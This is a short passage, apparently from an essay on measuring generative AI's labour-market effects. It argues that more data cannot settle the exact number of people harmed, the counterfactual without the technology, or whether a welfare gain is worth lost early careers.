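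Other gaps would remain however much data researchers collected. As with the job coach, they could narrow the range for the number of people harmed but not find the exact number. It also becomes harder to estimate what the world would have been like without generative AI as the technology spreads. And if total welfare has risen while some young people have lost the start of their careers, measuring both more exactly will not determine whether the trade-off was acceptable.
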